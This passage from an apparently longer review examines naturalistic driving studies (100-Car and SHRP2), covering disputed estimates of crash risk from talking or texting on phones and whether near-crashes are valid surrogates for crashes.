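If the explanation is that phoning keeps a driver's eyes on the road, banning it could do harm. But if drivers choose safe moments to phone, phoning could be dangerous and still produce the same data, and encouraging more of it could cause crashes.

Carsten and colleagues add that researchers are "at the mercy" of their participants, who may never enter the situation of interest. A study of how older women drive in the dark may take a long time to collect enough data, and asking them to drive at night would make it less natural. For testing a new safety device, Carsten and colleagues prefer field operational tests, in which people drive normally for a period with the device off and then with it on. They still value naturalistic studies for measuring how common behaviours are, recording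 the moments before real crashes and suggesting hypotheses.

Researchers at VTTI had already defended the method by pointing to gaps in police reports and experiments. Guo relies on the choice of baseline and the statistical model to control for other differences between crashes and ordinary driving.

This reduces the problem that Carsten and colleagues raise but does not remove it, because a model can adjust only for recorded factors. Removing it would require an experiment that tells drivers to dial at random moments in real traffic, which would be hard to justify ethically.

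How much the lack of control matters depends on the behaviour. Dialling takes a driver's eyes off the road, and long glances away were associated with more crashes and near-crashes. Complex tasks were also still linked to risk when researchers compared drivers with themselves. If drivers tend to dial at quieter moments, the true risk is probably higher than the estimate. For talking on a hand-held phone, the original interval of 0.9 to 1.8 is compatible with a slight benefit, no effect or a considerable danger, and the much larger SHRP2 study did not settle the question.

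## What the larger SHRP2 study found, and the dispute over phone conversation

The 100-Car Study recorded so few crashes that its risk estimates mostly describe near-crashes. SHRP2 recorded enough crashes for researchers to estimate risk from crashes alone. They have estimated the risks of texting, speeding, strong emotion and many other factors, but they still disagree about whether talking on a phone makes a crash more likely.

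### The database

SHRP2 followed about 3,400 drivers in 3,358 vehicles between 2010 and 2013 (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016, *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*). Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo each supplied more than a fifth of the data. The rest came from Durham in North Carolina, State College in Pennsylvania and Bloomington in Indiana.

The table compares the two studies. The figure for hours comes from TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, which also gives the distance as about 35 million miles. Dingus's *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results* gives 32.5 million.

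| | 100-Car Study | SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 241 | about 3,400 |
| Hours recorded | almost 43,000 | more than 1 million |
| Miles | 1.4 to 2.0 million | 32 to 35 million |
| Data | 6.4 terabytes | about 2 petabytes |
| Known crashes | 82 | 1,549 |
| Known near-crashes | 761 | 2,705 |

Reviewers checked who was driving in nearly all of the 6.5 million recordings. They removed about 15 percent, mostly because the driver had not consented. All but nine of the vehicles were driven at least once by someone who had not consented.

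They sorted the SHRP2 crashes into four levels of severity based on what the video and sensors showed. In the 100-Car Study, the levels depended on whether the police had filed a report.

| Level | What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| I | An injury, airbag deployment, rollover, tow or very hard impact | 112 |
| II | At least about $1,500 of damage, judged from the video, or a hard impact | 159 |
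| III | Contact or leaving the road, with little or no damage | 633 |
| IV | A low-risk tyre strike, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn | 637 |

These add up to 1,541. The other eight crashes are apparently rollovers missing from the public website. Hankey and colleagues do not know how many of the crashes the police heard about, so SHRP2 cannot confirm or refute the 100-Car estimate of unreported crashes.

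SHRP2's cars had about one known crash every 21,000 miles. The 100-Car rate was one every 17,000 to 25,000 miles, depending on which mileage total is correct, so the two studies agree well on crashes. They disagree on near-crashes, with one every 12,000 miles in SHRP2 and one every 1,800 to 2,700 miles in the 100-Car Study.

The gap probably comes mostly from how researchers searched for events, since drivers who crashed about as often are unlikely to have had four to seven times fewer near-crashes. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) reports that the software marked about 700,000 possible events. Reviewers started with the most violent ones because they mainly wanted to find crashes. Hankey and colleagues expect that many more near-crashes than crashes are still undetected.

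They drew 20,000 baseline epochs at random. Each driver's share depended on time spent driving above 5 miles per hour, and every driver supplied at least one epoch. In the 100-Car Study, cars with more events supplied more of the baseline, which gave risky drivers too much weight. The SHRP2 sample therefore gives a better estimate of how common a behaviour is.

A second person checked the coding of every crash and near-crash. In tests, reviewers agreed with experts on 88 percent of the answers for these events and 92 percent for baselines. Agreement was lowest on traffic density, at 63 and 68 percent, although most disagreements were by only one category.

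### 905 crashes and "model driving"

Dingus, Guo and colleagues published the main crash-only analysis, based on 905 crashes, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2016. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* describes these as "higher severity" crashes involving injury or property damage. About 70 percent of the 905 crashes were at Level III, so "higher severity" is accurate only in comparison with tyre strikes.

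They compared each behaviour with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. The table gives some of their odds ratios.

| Behaviour | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Speeding | about 13 |
| Dialling a hand-held phone | 12.2 |
| Visible anger, sadness, crying or agitation | about 10 |
| Texting | 6.1 |
| Reaching for a phone | 4.8 |
| Hand-held phone use of any kind | 3.6 |
| Browsing on a phone | 2.7 |
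| Talking on a hand-held phone | 2.2 |
| Distraction of any kind | 2.0 |

Drivers were doing something distracting more than half the time, close to the 54 percent in the 100-Car baseline. The PNAS paper reports distraction in 68 percent of the crashes. If the association is entirely causal, an odds ratio of 2.0 means that about half of those crashes, or a third of all crashes, would not have happened without the distraction.

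The figure for speeding may be too high because reviewers knew which clips ended in a crash. Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, counted the driving errors in a later version of the same data. Among drivers who crashed while doing no secondary task, the most common error was driving too fast for safety but within the speed limit, whereas in ordinary driving it was breaking the limit. A reviewer who has watched a car slide off a wet bend knows that it was going too fast, but might have seen nothing wrong if the same car had got round the bend.

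Some behaviours with a bad reputation were rare or absent in the crashes, including applying make-up and following too closely. This shows only that they cause few crashes overall, though Virginia Tech presents it as a finding about risk. If drivers spent a thousandth of their time applying make-up, 905 crashes would include about one case if it were harmless and about three if it tripled the risk. Even with tripled risk, finding none would not be very surprising.

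Interacting with a child in the back seat had an odds ratio below 1. Parents may drive more carefully with a child in the car, or drive at safer times of day, so the result is not evidence that the interaction itself prevents crashes.

### Four odds ratios for the same phone calls

Dingus notes in his slides that comparing with model driving raises the odds ratios. For example, drivers' eyelids were mostly closed more than 12 percent of the time in about 10 percent of crashes and 6 percent of baselines. Comparing this drowsy driving with all other driving gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, but Dingus reports 2.8 because he compared it only with model driving.

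The PNAS paper reported an odds ratio of 2.2 for hand-held conversation but did not publish the counts behind it. Young, a driving-safety consultant, searched the database for counts that would reproduce the ratio, then changed which drivers he included.

| Comparison | Crashes: talking / not talking | Baselines: talking / not talking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, with or without other tasks, against no task | 34 / 235 | 626 / 9,420 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.2) |
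| Talking and nothing else, against no task | 16 / 235 | 534 / 9,420 | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) |
| Talking plus another task, against no task | 18 / 235 | 92 / 9,420 | 7.8 (4.4 to 13.3) |
| Talking, with or without other tasks, against all driving without talking | 34 / 742 | 626 / 18,991 | 1.4 (0.95 to 2.0) |

In 18 of the 34 crashes, the driver was doing something besides talking, such as adjusting a control on the dashboard. Nobody in the comparison group was doing anything else. The figure of 2.2 therefore includes the risk of the other tasks, and Young is right that it is not a good estimate for conversation alone.

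The best comparison depends on the question. Suppose the commuter from the earlier example is on a call. If she would otherwise give the road her full attention, the right comparison is with drivers who are only driving. But she might hang up and reach for her sandwich, so a comparison with everything drivers normally do gives a more realistic prediction of what would happen if people stopped phoning.

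Young also removed every clip that contained a driving error, such as speeding or cutting a corner, which reduced the odds ratios to 0.94 and 0.92. This step is harder to justify, because a driver might cut a corner because they were on the phone, and removing that crash would hide some of the harm. Young argues that the errors usually start before the secondary tasks, but concedes that the database lacks the times needed to test this.

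In ordinary driving, drivers made errors in 8.6 percent of clips with a call and 8.3 percent of clips with no task, which gives his argument some support. But the estimate of 0.94 is based on only about five crashes during calls, and its interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3, so it adds little to what the table already shows.

Young also found a problem with the term "model driving". The PNAS comparison removed drowsy, drunk and distracted drivers but apparently kept those who were speeding or making other errors. Drivers making such errors made up 8 percent of the model drivers in the baseline and 60 percent of those who crashed.

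### Which crashes count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tested whether the results depend on how serious the crashes are. Its *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015) describes an analysis of 1,465 SHRP2 crashes, 42 percent of which were low-risk tyre strikes. Only 7 percent were in the most severe category, and none was fatal.

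When the researchers counted all the crashes, handling a phone and using the car's own controls or screens significantly raised the odds of a crash, but talking on a phone and eating did not. When they left out the tyre strikes, every odds ratio rose, to about 5 for handling a phone, and all were statistically significant.

Counting tyre strikes as crashes can understate a risk if tyre strikes have little to do with distraction. Suppose a behaviour takes up 2 percent of ordinary driving, multiplies the odds of other crashes by five and has no effect on tyre strikes. If 42 of every 100 crashes are tyre strikes, the odds ratio for all crashes is only about 3.2.

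The IIHS researchers did not adjust for differences in drivers or driving conditions, and they compared each behaviour with driving without any secondary task. Their result for talking may therefore have the same problem as the PNAS paper's figure of 2.2.

Crash severity seems to matter less above the level of tyre strikes, although the evidence is thin. Owens and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for texting of 2.2 in minor crashes and 2.3 in moderate and severe ones, but both intervals included 1.

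The type of crash made a larger difference. Handling a phone had an odds ratio of 1.8 for all crashes, 3.2 when the car left the road and 7.8 when it hit the vehicle ahead, although the last estimate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 37. Including crashes in which a stationary car is hit from behind lowers the overall odds ratio, because it matters little in those crashes whether the driver in front was texting.

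### Talking on a phone: a fourfold risk or none?

The highest estimates of the risk from phone conversation come from studies of phone records. Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997) studied drivers in crashes that caused substantial damage but no injuries, and compared each driver's calls in the ten minutes before the crash with their calls in the same period the day before. They found that phoning roughly quadrupled the risk of a crash, with no sign that hands-free phones were safer. McEvoy and colleagues (2005) used a similar method for drivers treated in hospital after a crash, and also found about a fourfold increase.

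Laboratory experiments had similar results. In an experiment by Strayer and Johnston (2001), volunteers used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen and had to press a button when it flashed red. They missed about twice as many red signals while talking on a phone. Strayer, Drews and Johnston (2003) found that people on a phone in a driving simulator were worse at remembering billboards, even ones they had looked at directly. Strayer, Drews and Crouch (2006) found that drivers braked later and had more simulated collisions when they were on the phone than when they were not.

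These experiments are the main evidence for *cognitive distraction*, which *Is the Technology in Your Car Driving You to Distraction* (2017) describes as the withdrawal of attention from driving. A driver can be cognitively distracted with eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel.

Most naturalistic estimates are much lower. Virginia Tech (2009) reported that in cars talking raised the risk far less than dialling did, and that in trucks it did not raise the risk at all. Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of hand-held and hands-free cell phone use on driving performance*, recruited people who said they talked on the phone at the wheel at least once a day. These drivers were on a call for 10.6 percent of the time the vehicle was in use. Handling the phone raised their rate of crashes, near-crashes and milder conflicts, but the calls themselves did not.

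Owens and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using the case-crossover design. For each of 566 crashes, they looked for up to four stretches of driving, each six seconds long, from the same driver's previous three months. The stretches had to match the crash on weekday or weekend, time of day, speed, weather, light, traffic and type of area. They found 1,749 such stretches. Texting had an odds ratio of 2.2 (1.1 to 4.6), about a third of the PNAS figure.

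| Source | Events | Compared with | Odds ratio for talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klauer and colleagues, 100-Car | Crashes and near-crashes | Attentive driving | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) |
| PNAS paper, SHRP2 | Crashes | Model driving | 2.2 (1.6 to 3.1) |
| Young, SHRP2, talking only | Crashes | No secondary task | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) |
| Owens and colleagues, SHRP2 | Crashes | Same driver, no secondary task | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.7) |
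| Owens and colleagues, SHRP2 | Crashes | Same driver, any driving without a hand-held call | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.5) |

All of these except the 100-Car estimate use largely the same SHRP2 crashes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Young pools his adjusted result with seven earlier estimates and concludes that conversation lowers the risk by more than a quarter, to 0.72 (0.60 to 0.88). The interval accounts for chance but not for drivers choosing safe moments to talk.

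### Was everyone driving the day before?

A weakness in the phone-record studies could explain much of the difference. The researchers relied on interviews to find out whether people had been driving at the same time on the previous day. If some people remembered wrongly, the estimated risk could be too high.

Suppose 100 people crash. They use their phones only in the car, where they are on a call in 10 percent of ten-minute periods. The calls are harmless. About ten of the people are on a call in the ten minutes before the crash. If all 100 were driving at the same time the day before, about ten were on a call then too, and the estimated risk ratio is 1. If only 25 were driving, two or three were on a call, and the estimate is about 4.

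SHRP2's recordings show who was driving. Owens and colleagues found that only 84 of 900 crashes (9 percent) involved a driver who had also been on the road the day before, within ten minutes of the same time. Redelmeier and Tibshirani had put the share at 50 percent, and McEvoy and colleagues at 33 percent.

If the 9 percent figure also applied to the earlier drivers, most of those who said they had been driving were wrong, and the error could explain nearly all of the fourfold risk. But the earlier drivers may have kept more regular hours. Many of them must also have used their phones outside the car, which would make the error smaller.

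Owens and colleagues then repeated the day-before comparison with those 84 crashes. Four drivers were talking before the crash and four at the matching time, for an odds ratio of 1.0. The researchers describe the results as markedly different from the earlier studies, but the interval runs from 0.25 to 4.0, so this test alone barely rules out a fourfold risk.

The timing of calls is another possible source of error. Phone records show when a call took place, but investigators often have to estimate when the crash happened. If their estimate is a few minutes too late, a call for help made after the crash can look like a call made before it. Fitch and colleagues avoided this problem by combining phone records with continuous video, and found no increased risk. Their study does not show how often earlier researchers made this mistake.

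### Do drivers choose when to talk?

Simulator experiments and naturalistic studies could both be right, because drivers on real roads can ignore the phone, slow down or stop talking when traffic gets difficult.

Owens and colleagues tested part of this explanation by matching driving conditions. If talking looked safe only because drivers called on quiet roads or in good weather, matching should have revealed the danger, but it did not. They also matched speed, so the low estimate cannot simply reflect drivers slowing down to talk.

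Their categories were too broad to capture every adjustment drivers make while on the phone. A driver might leave a bigger gap to the car ahead or stop talking before a junction, and neither would affect the matching. These adjustments would be part of the real effect of phoning, since drivers make them on ordinary calls, but they would not protect someone who had to talk at a bad moment.

The results for handling a phone are weak evidence that drivers do adjust. Handling a phone had an odds ratio of 2.5 in light traffic and 1.3 in heavier traffic, though the intervals overlap. Owens and colleagues suggest that drivers allow themselves to look away for longer when the road is clear. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, for example by letting some volunteers in a simulator choose when to take a call and giving others no choice.

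Conversation may also reduce some risks while raising others. Owens and colleagues cite road experiments in which people on a call looked straight ahead more and scanned their surroundings less. That could help a driver notice the car in front braking, but make them more likely to miss a cyclist coming from the side. In an early analysis of SHRP2 data, Victor and colleagues (2015) found an odds ratio of just 0.1 between talking on the phone and crashes or near-crashes with the vehicle ahead.

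The few crashes during hand-held calls were often of a different kind. In Owens and colleagues' data, the car left the road in 15 of the 21 crashes during a call, compared with 62 of the 170 with no secondary task. Young found that the most common error in crashes during calls was a bad turn or a cut corner, in 12 of 34 cases. Perhaps these drivers had trouble steering with one hand. If so, part of any risk comes from holding the phone, and a hands-free call would avoid that part.

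SHRP2 has too few hands-free calls to check whether hands-free conversation affects crash risk. Dingus found such calls in two of the 905 crashes. Owens and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.09 for hands-free conversation, but they advise treating it with great caution because it also depends on two crashes.

### What the cameras cannot see

Cameras cannot show how much of a driver's attention a conversation takes up. Reviewers can still see hand-held calls and crashes, so any harm from the mental load should appear in the odds ratio. But some drivers in the comparison clips may look attentive while worrying about work, which would make the measured difference in risk smaller.

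Hands-free calls are harder to identify. SHRP2 recorded sound only when a driver pressed a button, so someone on a hands-free call can look much like someone singing along to the radio.

Dingus looked for cognitive distraction by a process of elimination. Reviewers searched for crashes in which the driver was looking ahead but reacted late or not at all, and found very few. When Dingus removed activities that also involved a hand or an occasional glance away, the remaining odds ratios were close to 1. This is good evidence that few crashes involve a driver who stares at the road and never reacts, but weaker evidence against small delays, because a reviewer would probably not notice that a driver had braked a few tenths of a second late.

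In later studies of mentally demanding tasks, the results again depended on what kind of driving the tasks were compared with. *The prevalence of and crash risk associated with primarily cognitive secondary tasks*, an analysis of 3,454 SHRP2 drivers, found no increase in risk compared with all driving, but a significant increase compared with model driving. *The Effects of Cognitive Executive Load on Driving Crashes and Near-Crashes*, a thesis that compared such tasks with driving without secondary tasks, found that they raised the risk of crashes and near-crashes, especially when drivers combined two of them. These effects appeared only in young drivers.

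### Too few serious crashes

Conversation could still be dangerous in the kinds of crash that SHRP2 rarely recorded. Drivers were on a hand-held call in 3.2 percent of the baseline. At that rate, three or four of the 112 most severe crashes would involve a call if calls were harmless, and about seven would if calls doubled the risk. Chance could easily hide a difference that small.

Owens and colleagues found only five drivers on a hand-held call in 187 moderate and severe crashes. The odds ratio for such calls, compared with all driving without one, was 0.5, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.5. A fourfold risk is therefore unlikely for moderate and severe crashes too, but these crashes involved few injuries and no deaths.

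Together, the naturalistic results make it unlikely that talking on a hand-held phone quadruples crash risk in ordinary driving. They are compatible with no effect, a modest increase or a small benefit. The evidence that texting is dangerous is much stronger, because texting raised the risk even when Owens and colleagues compared drivers with themselves in similar conditions.

IIHS's earlier research found that laws against phoning while driving reduced phone use but not crashes. That could mean talking on the phone is harmless, but IIHS suggests that drivers may have switched to hands-free calls or found other distractions.

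Phone data could provide a larger number of serious crashes to study. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* compares police reports of 1,543 single-vehicle crashes with data from apps that record driving and phone use. The apps detected far more phone use in the ten seconds before impact than the police had recorded. App data can cover many more drivers than a study that has to install cameras, and can show whether a driver used a phone seconds before a crash, but it cannot show where the driver was looking.

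## Can near-crashes stand in for crashes?

SHRP2 recorded 112 crashes at its highest severity level, or about one every 300,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one such crash every 25 years, but a near-crash about once a year. Researchers who want to know what causes serious crashes therefore have good reason to study near-crashes instead, or to count the two together.

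Researchers running smaller studies have little choice but to use near-crashes. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) mentions one study of 40 teenage drivers and another of 20 older drivers, both with too few crashes for a risk analysis. Even the 100-Car Study recorded only five crashes in which the driver was doing a complex secondary task, such as dialling or reading.

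Near-crashes used this way are *surrogates*, meaning frequent, mild events that researchers study in place of rare, serious ones. Frequency alone does not make an event a good surrogate. Guo and colleagues give the example of a workplace where people often hurt their hands on a machine and are occasionally killed by objects falling from the roof. Counting hand injuries would give plenty of data, but none of it would help prevent the deaths.

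### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that minor events reveal the causes of serious ones comes largely from H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer of the mid-20th century. His triangle has one major injury at the top, 29 minor injuries in the middle and 300 unsafe acts at the base. People often also take it to mean that all three levels have the same causes. If they do, a company can prevent major injuries by reducing unsafe acts.

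Knipling and af Wåhlberg, in *The Heterogeneity Principle*, cite industrial cases in which safety programmes reduced minor injuries much more than major ones. They also note that Heinrich wrote in 1941 that accidents with and without injuries had mostly identical causes, but the 1980 edition of his book said the causes of severe accidents might be different.

Dingus and colleagues drew a version of the triangle for conflicts with a vehicle ahead. For every million miles, they report 8.7 crashes, 214 near-crashes and 3,822 incidents, or roughly 1 to 25 to 440. But they divided the crashes by 1.84 million miles and the other events by 1.37 million. Undoing the division gives the approximate counts:

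8.7 × 1.84 = 16 crashes

214 × 1.37 = 293 near-crashes

3,822 × 1.37 = 5,236 incidents

These counts are in the ratio 1 to 18 to 327. Using two mileages is defensible because the team could learn of a crash from the driver even when the equipment was not working. But the published ratio is right only if the team learned of nearly all such crashes.

The ratio also depends on what researchers count and how thoroughly they search. Guo and colleagues cite computer simulations of traffic with about 20,000 conflicts for every crash. The original SHRP2 database listed 2,705 near-crashes, fewer than two per crash. *Why Studying Near Crashes Matters*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a later analysis of 4,818 near-crashes.

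### Different crashes have different ratios

The 100-Car counts, which Guo and colleagues list by type of conflict, show that the ratio differs between kinds of crash, so researchers cannot correct for a poor search by multiplying by a constant. The last column leaves out Level IV crashes, which are low-force contacts and tyre strikes.

| Conflict with | Near-crashes | Crashes | Near-crashes per crash | Crashes above Level IV |
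|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 380 | 15 | 25 | 9 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 115 | 1 | 115 | 1 |
| Vehicle behind | 70 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| No other vehicle | 48 | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| Object or obstacle | 6 | 9 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Oncoming traffic | 27 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Vehicle crossing at a junction | 27 | 0 | – | 0 |

Some of the variation in the ratio of near-crashes to crashes comes from kerb strikes. Excluding Level IV crashes, which include these strikes, raises the ratio for single-vehicle events from two near-crashes per crash to eight. The ratio for conflicts with a vehicle ahead is then 42, which is still about five times as high.

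The search also affected the ratios. Dingus and colleagues explain that the rear radar did not directly measure how hard a following vehicle was braking, so reviewers probably confirmed only the most severe conflicts with vehicles behind. The true number of these near-crashes may have been much higher than 70.

Even within one type of conflict, the ratio depends on what the other vehicle was doing. The next table shows this for a slightly smaller set of conflicts with a vehicle ahead.

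| The vehicle ahead | Near-crashes | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Was slowing | 148 | 0 |
| Had stopped for up to 2 seconds | 74 | 7 |
| Had stopped for more than 2 seconds | 41 | 6 |
| Was moving at a slower, steady speed | 5 | 0 |

If all these conflicts had been equally likely to end in a crash, there would have been less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that none of the 13 crashes involved a slowing vehicle. One likely reason, according to Dingus and colleagues, is that drivers judge the distance of a moving vehicle better than that of a stationary one.

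The difference matters for brake light design. More than half of the near-crashes involved a slowing vehicle, so a designer guided by them might focus on showing how hard a vehicle is braking. But all the crashes involved a stopped vehicle, which suggests that drivers need more help recognising that the vehicle ahead has stopped.

### What this does to a pooled estimate

Single-vehicle events make up 35 percent of the crashes with complete data, but only 9 percent of crashes and near-crashes combined. Conflicts with a vehicle ahead make up 22 percent of those crashes and 48 percent of the combined events. An odds ratio based on the combined events therefore mainly estimates the risk of nearly hitting the vehicle ahead.

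Consider a behaviour that makes single-vehicle events five times as likely and has no effect on any others. If these events normally make up 35 percent of the total, the behaviour raises the overall risk to:

0.35 × 5 + 0.65 = 2.4 times the normal level

If they make up 9 percent, the increase is much smaller:

0.09 × 5 + 0.91 = 1.4 times the normal level

The behaviour is equally dangerous in both calculations, but the mix of events has changed. Pooling would have the opposite effect on the estimate for a behaviour that mainly affects how closely people follow other cars.

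### When it is safe to add near-crashes

Guo and colleagues say that a good surrogate should have the same or similar causes as a crash, and should become more or less frequent as crashes do. They judge a pooled estimate by its precision, which they measure by the width of the confidence interval, and by its bias, which is its difference from an estimate based on crashes alone.

They illustrate this with an invented study in which drivers were distracted in 10 of 15 crashes and 50 of 150 baseline epochs. The table shows the effect of adding 45 near-crashes.

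| Events counted | Distracted | Not distracted | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 10 | 5 | 4.0 (1.4 to 11.8) |
| Plus three near-crashes per crash in both groups | 40 | 20 | 4.0 (2.1 to 7.5) |
| Plus 1.5 per crash for distracted drivers and six for the others | 25 | 35 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.6) |

In the second row, the near-crashes make the estimate more precise without changing it. In the third, they hide the danger completely.

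The proof starts from the odds ratio, where A and B count crashes with and without the behaviour, and C and D count baseline epochs. If there are λ near-crashes for every crash in both groups, A and B are both multiplied by (1 + λ), which cancels out:

[A(1 + λ) × D] ÷ [B(1 + λ) × C] = (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

The width of the confidence interval depends on 1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D. Adding near-crashes divides the first two terms by (1 + λ), which narrows the interval.

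If the ratio differs between the groups, the two estimates are related like this:

crash-only odds ratio = pooled odds ratio × (share of events with the behaviour that were crashes ÷ share of events without it that were crashes)

In the third row, 40 percent of the distracted drivers' events were crashes, compared with 14.3 percent of the other drivers' events. Multiplying 1.43 by 40 ÷ 14.3 gives 4, the crash-only figure.

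A behaviour can cause crashes by putting drivers in dangerous situations more often, or by making it harder for them to avoid a crash once they are in one. Near-crash data are good evidence of the first effect, but can miss the second because they include only drivers who avoided a crash.

### How the real estimates changed

In the 100-Car data, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied significantly with traffic density, road surface and the shape of the road. It did not vary significantly with the driver's age or sex, lighting or weather. Guo and colleagues caution that the non-significant results may be due only to the small number of crashes.

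They still describe the relationship between crashes and near-crashes as strong, partly because R-squared, a measure of how closely points follow a straight line, was as high as 0.99. This is weak evidence, because R-squared was 0.99 for road surface even though there were 13 near-crashes per crash on dry roads and only one per crash on snow. Dry roads had most of the crashes and most of the near-crashes, which is enough to produce a high R-squared. Any count that rises with the amount of driving on each surface would probably fit about as well.

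Guo and colleagues tested this directly by calculating odds ratios for five factors with and without near-crashes. They used 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 17,344 baseline epochs.

| Factor | Crashes only | Crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.1 (3.9 to 12.9) | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.4) |
| Complex secondary tasks | 5.6 (2.2 to 14.0) | 4.3 (3.1 to 5.9) |
| Wet, icy or snowy road | 3.1 (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.6 (1.3 to 1.9) |
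| Rain, snow or fog | 1.8 (0.9 to 3.6) | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.4) |
| Darkness, dawn or dusk | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.3) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.4) |

All five estimates that pool crashes with near-crashes are lower and more precise than those from crashes alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that pooling gives a conservative estimate, so a factor that raises risk in the pooled data raises crash risk by at least as much.

The pattern makes sense for these factors because a drowsy driver reacts more slowly and a car takes longer to stop on a wet road, so more conflicts in these conditions should end in a crash. But the evidence for a general rule is weak. Weather and road surface overlap, and the difference between crashes and near-crashes is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only for road surface.

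The study's own figures also contain a clear exception. Crashes made up 14 percent of crashes and near-crashes combined in free-flowing traffic (41 crashes and 244 near-crashes), but under 4 percent in denser, stable traffic (7 crashes and 191 near-crashes). Pooling the two kinds of event would therefore make the estimated risk in the denser traffic, relative to free-flowing traffic, about four times as high as an estimate from crashes alone. Pooling can exaggerate the risk from something that causes many near-crashes but few crashes.

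A narrow confidence interval can also be misleading. For drowsiness, the interval for crashes and near-crashes combined ends at 5.4, well below the crash-only estimate of 7.1. Pooling gives a precise estimate of how much drowsiness raises the risk of a crash or near-crash, but that estimate is little help in determining whether the figure for crashes alone is 4, 7 or 12.

### Drivers who never reacted

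Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in how often drivers reacted at the last moment, which they did in 66 percent of crashes and 95 percent of near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in five of 14 crashes and in all 377 near-crashes for which Guo and colleagues report a response.

This is partly a matter of definition, because a close pass in which nobody reacts counts as an incident, not a near-crash.

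Guo and colleagues argue that near-crashes can still serve as a surrogate for crashes despite this difference. They count distraction, drowsiness and bad weather as causes, and treat the driver's reaction as part of the outcome. Two drivers may look down at their phones in the same situation, and the one who looks up in time has a near-crash instead of a crash.

Knipling disputes this in *Naturalistic Driving Events*. He is a road-safety researcher who helped write the 1996 study of inattention and the main 100-Car report. He points out that crash investigators often treat a missing or faulty reaction as the cause of a crash. Falling asleep, failing to notice a hazard and steering too sharply in response to one together account for 65 percent of the known driver errors in a national study of serious truck crashes, and 63 percent in a national study of crashes in general.

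Each position is reasonable for some crashes. If a driver glances away for two seconds, it may be a matter of luck whether the car ahead stops during the first second or the last. A driver who is fast asleep is unlikely to make a successful emergency manoeuvre, so near-crashes may not reflect most of the danger from sleep.

### Do these events represent serious crashes?

Knipling objects more broadly to combining hard braking, swerves, close approaches and lane drifts in one data set and treating the total as a measure of safety. Researchers choose the event types and thresholds, and those choices determine how much of the total each type makes up. Nothing ensures that the mixture resembles the crashes that hurt people.

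He argues that those are the crashes that matter. Crashes with a definite injury or a death make up about 11 percent of police-reported crashes involving large trucks, but account for 80 to 90 percent of the known harm. The 100-Car Study recorded more than 9,000 events, but the police knew of only 12 of the crashes with complete data.

His strongest evidence is a comparison of 915 events in a naturalistic truck study with the injury and fatal crashes in the national truck study.

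| | Events in the naturalistic study | Injury and fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The truck driver took no evasive action | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| The truck hit, or nearly hit, a vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| An oncoming vehicle crossed into the truck's path | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| The truck was at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |
| The truck driver was asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The last row is especially important because researchers have used the total number of events to study fatigue and the legal limits on truckers' hours. In one truck study that Knipling cites, events were about 1.9 times as likely when drivers seemed less tired. In another, events were least common before dawn, when crashes caused by falling asleep are most common. An alert driver in heavy daytime traffic may have more reasons to brake hard. A researcher who treated the total as a measure of fatigue could conclude that driving through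 the night is safe.

A later study tried to capture more cases of fatigue by adding 1,118 lane drifts to 1,075 other events. Knipling compares this to "cooking without a recipe", because the researchers had no crash data they could use to decide how many drifts to add. Earlier research had also found that drivers were distracted in 77.5 percent of lane drifts, so many of the new events probably had little to do with fatigue.

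Knipling applies the same argument to the 100-Car Study. He counts 54 percent of its crashes but only 8 percent of its near-crashes as single-vehicle events, which include collisions with parked cars and obstacles. Knipling and af Wåhlberg later wrote that this difference alone is enough to disprove the claim that near-crashes are representative of crashes.

That goes too far, because most of these crashes were trivial. Of the 12 police-reported crashes, eight (67 percent) were rear-end collisions and only two were single-vehicle events by Knipling's definition. The rear-end share is fairly close to the 59 percent of near-crashes that involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind. Twelve crashes are too few to establish that the two groups are similar, but they show that the 54 percent figure is a poor guide to serious crashes.

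Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite more data on this point from SHRP2, though for a different purpose. Rear-end collisions made up 54 percent of the 98 most severe crashes in the insurance institute's analysis, but only 12 percent of the 597 minor contacts. Cars leaving the road made up 12 percent of the severe crashes and 64 percent of the minor contacts. Near-crashes may therefore resemble SHRP2's more serious crashes, by type of conflict, better than its minor crashes do.

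This replies to one of Knipling's comparisons but not to his main argument. The truck events were clearly unlike serious truck crashes, and researchers cannot assume that another mixture of events will resemble serious crashes more closely. Guo and colleagues themselves write that "there is no debate" that crashes and near-crashes are different kinds of event, and they defend near-crashes only as a surrogate for particular purposes.

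### Extrapolating from the worst near-crashes

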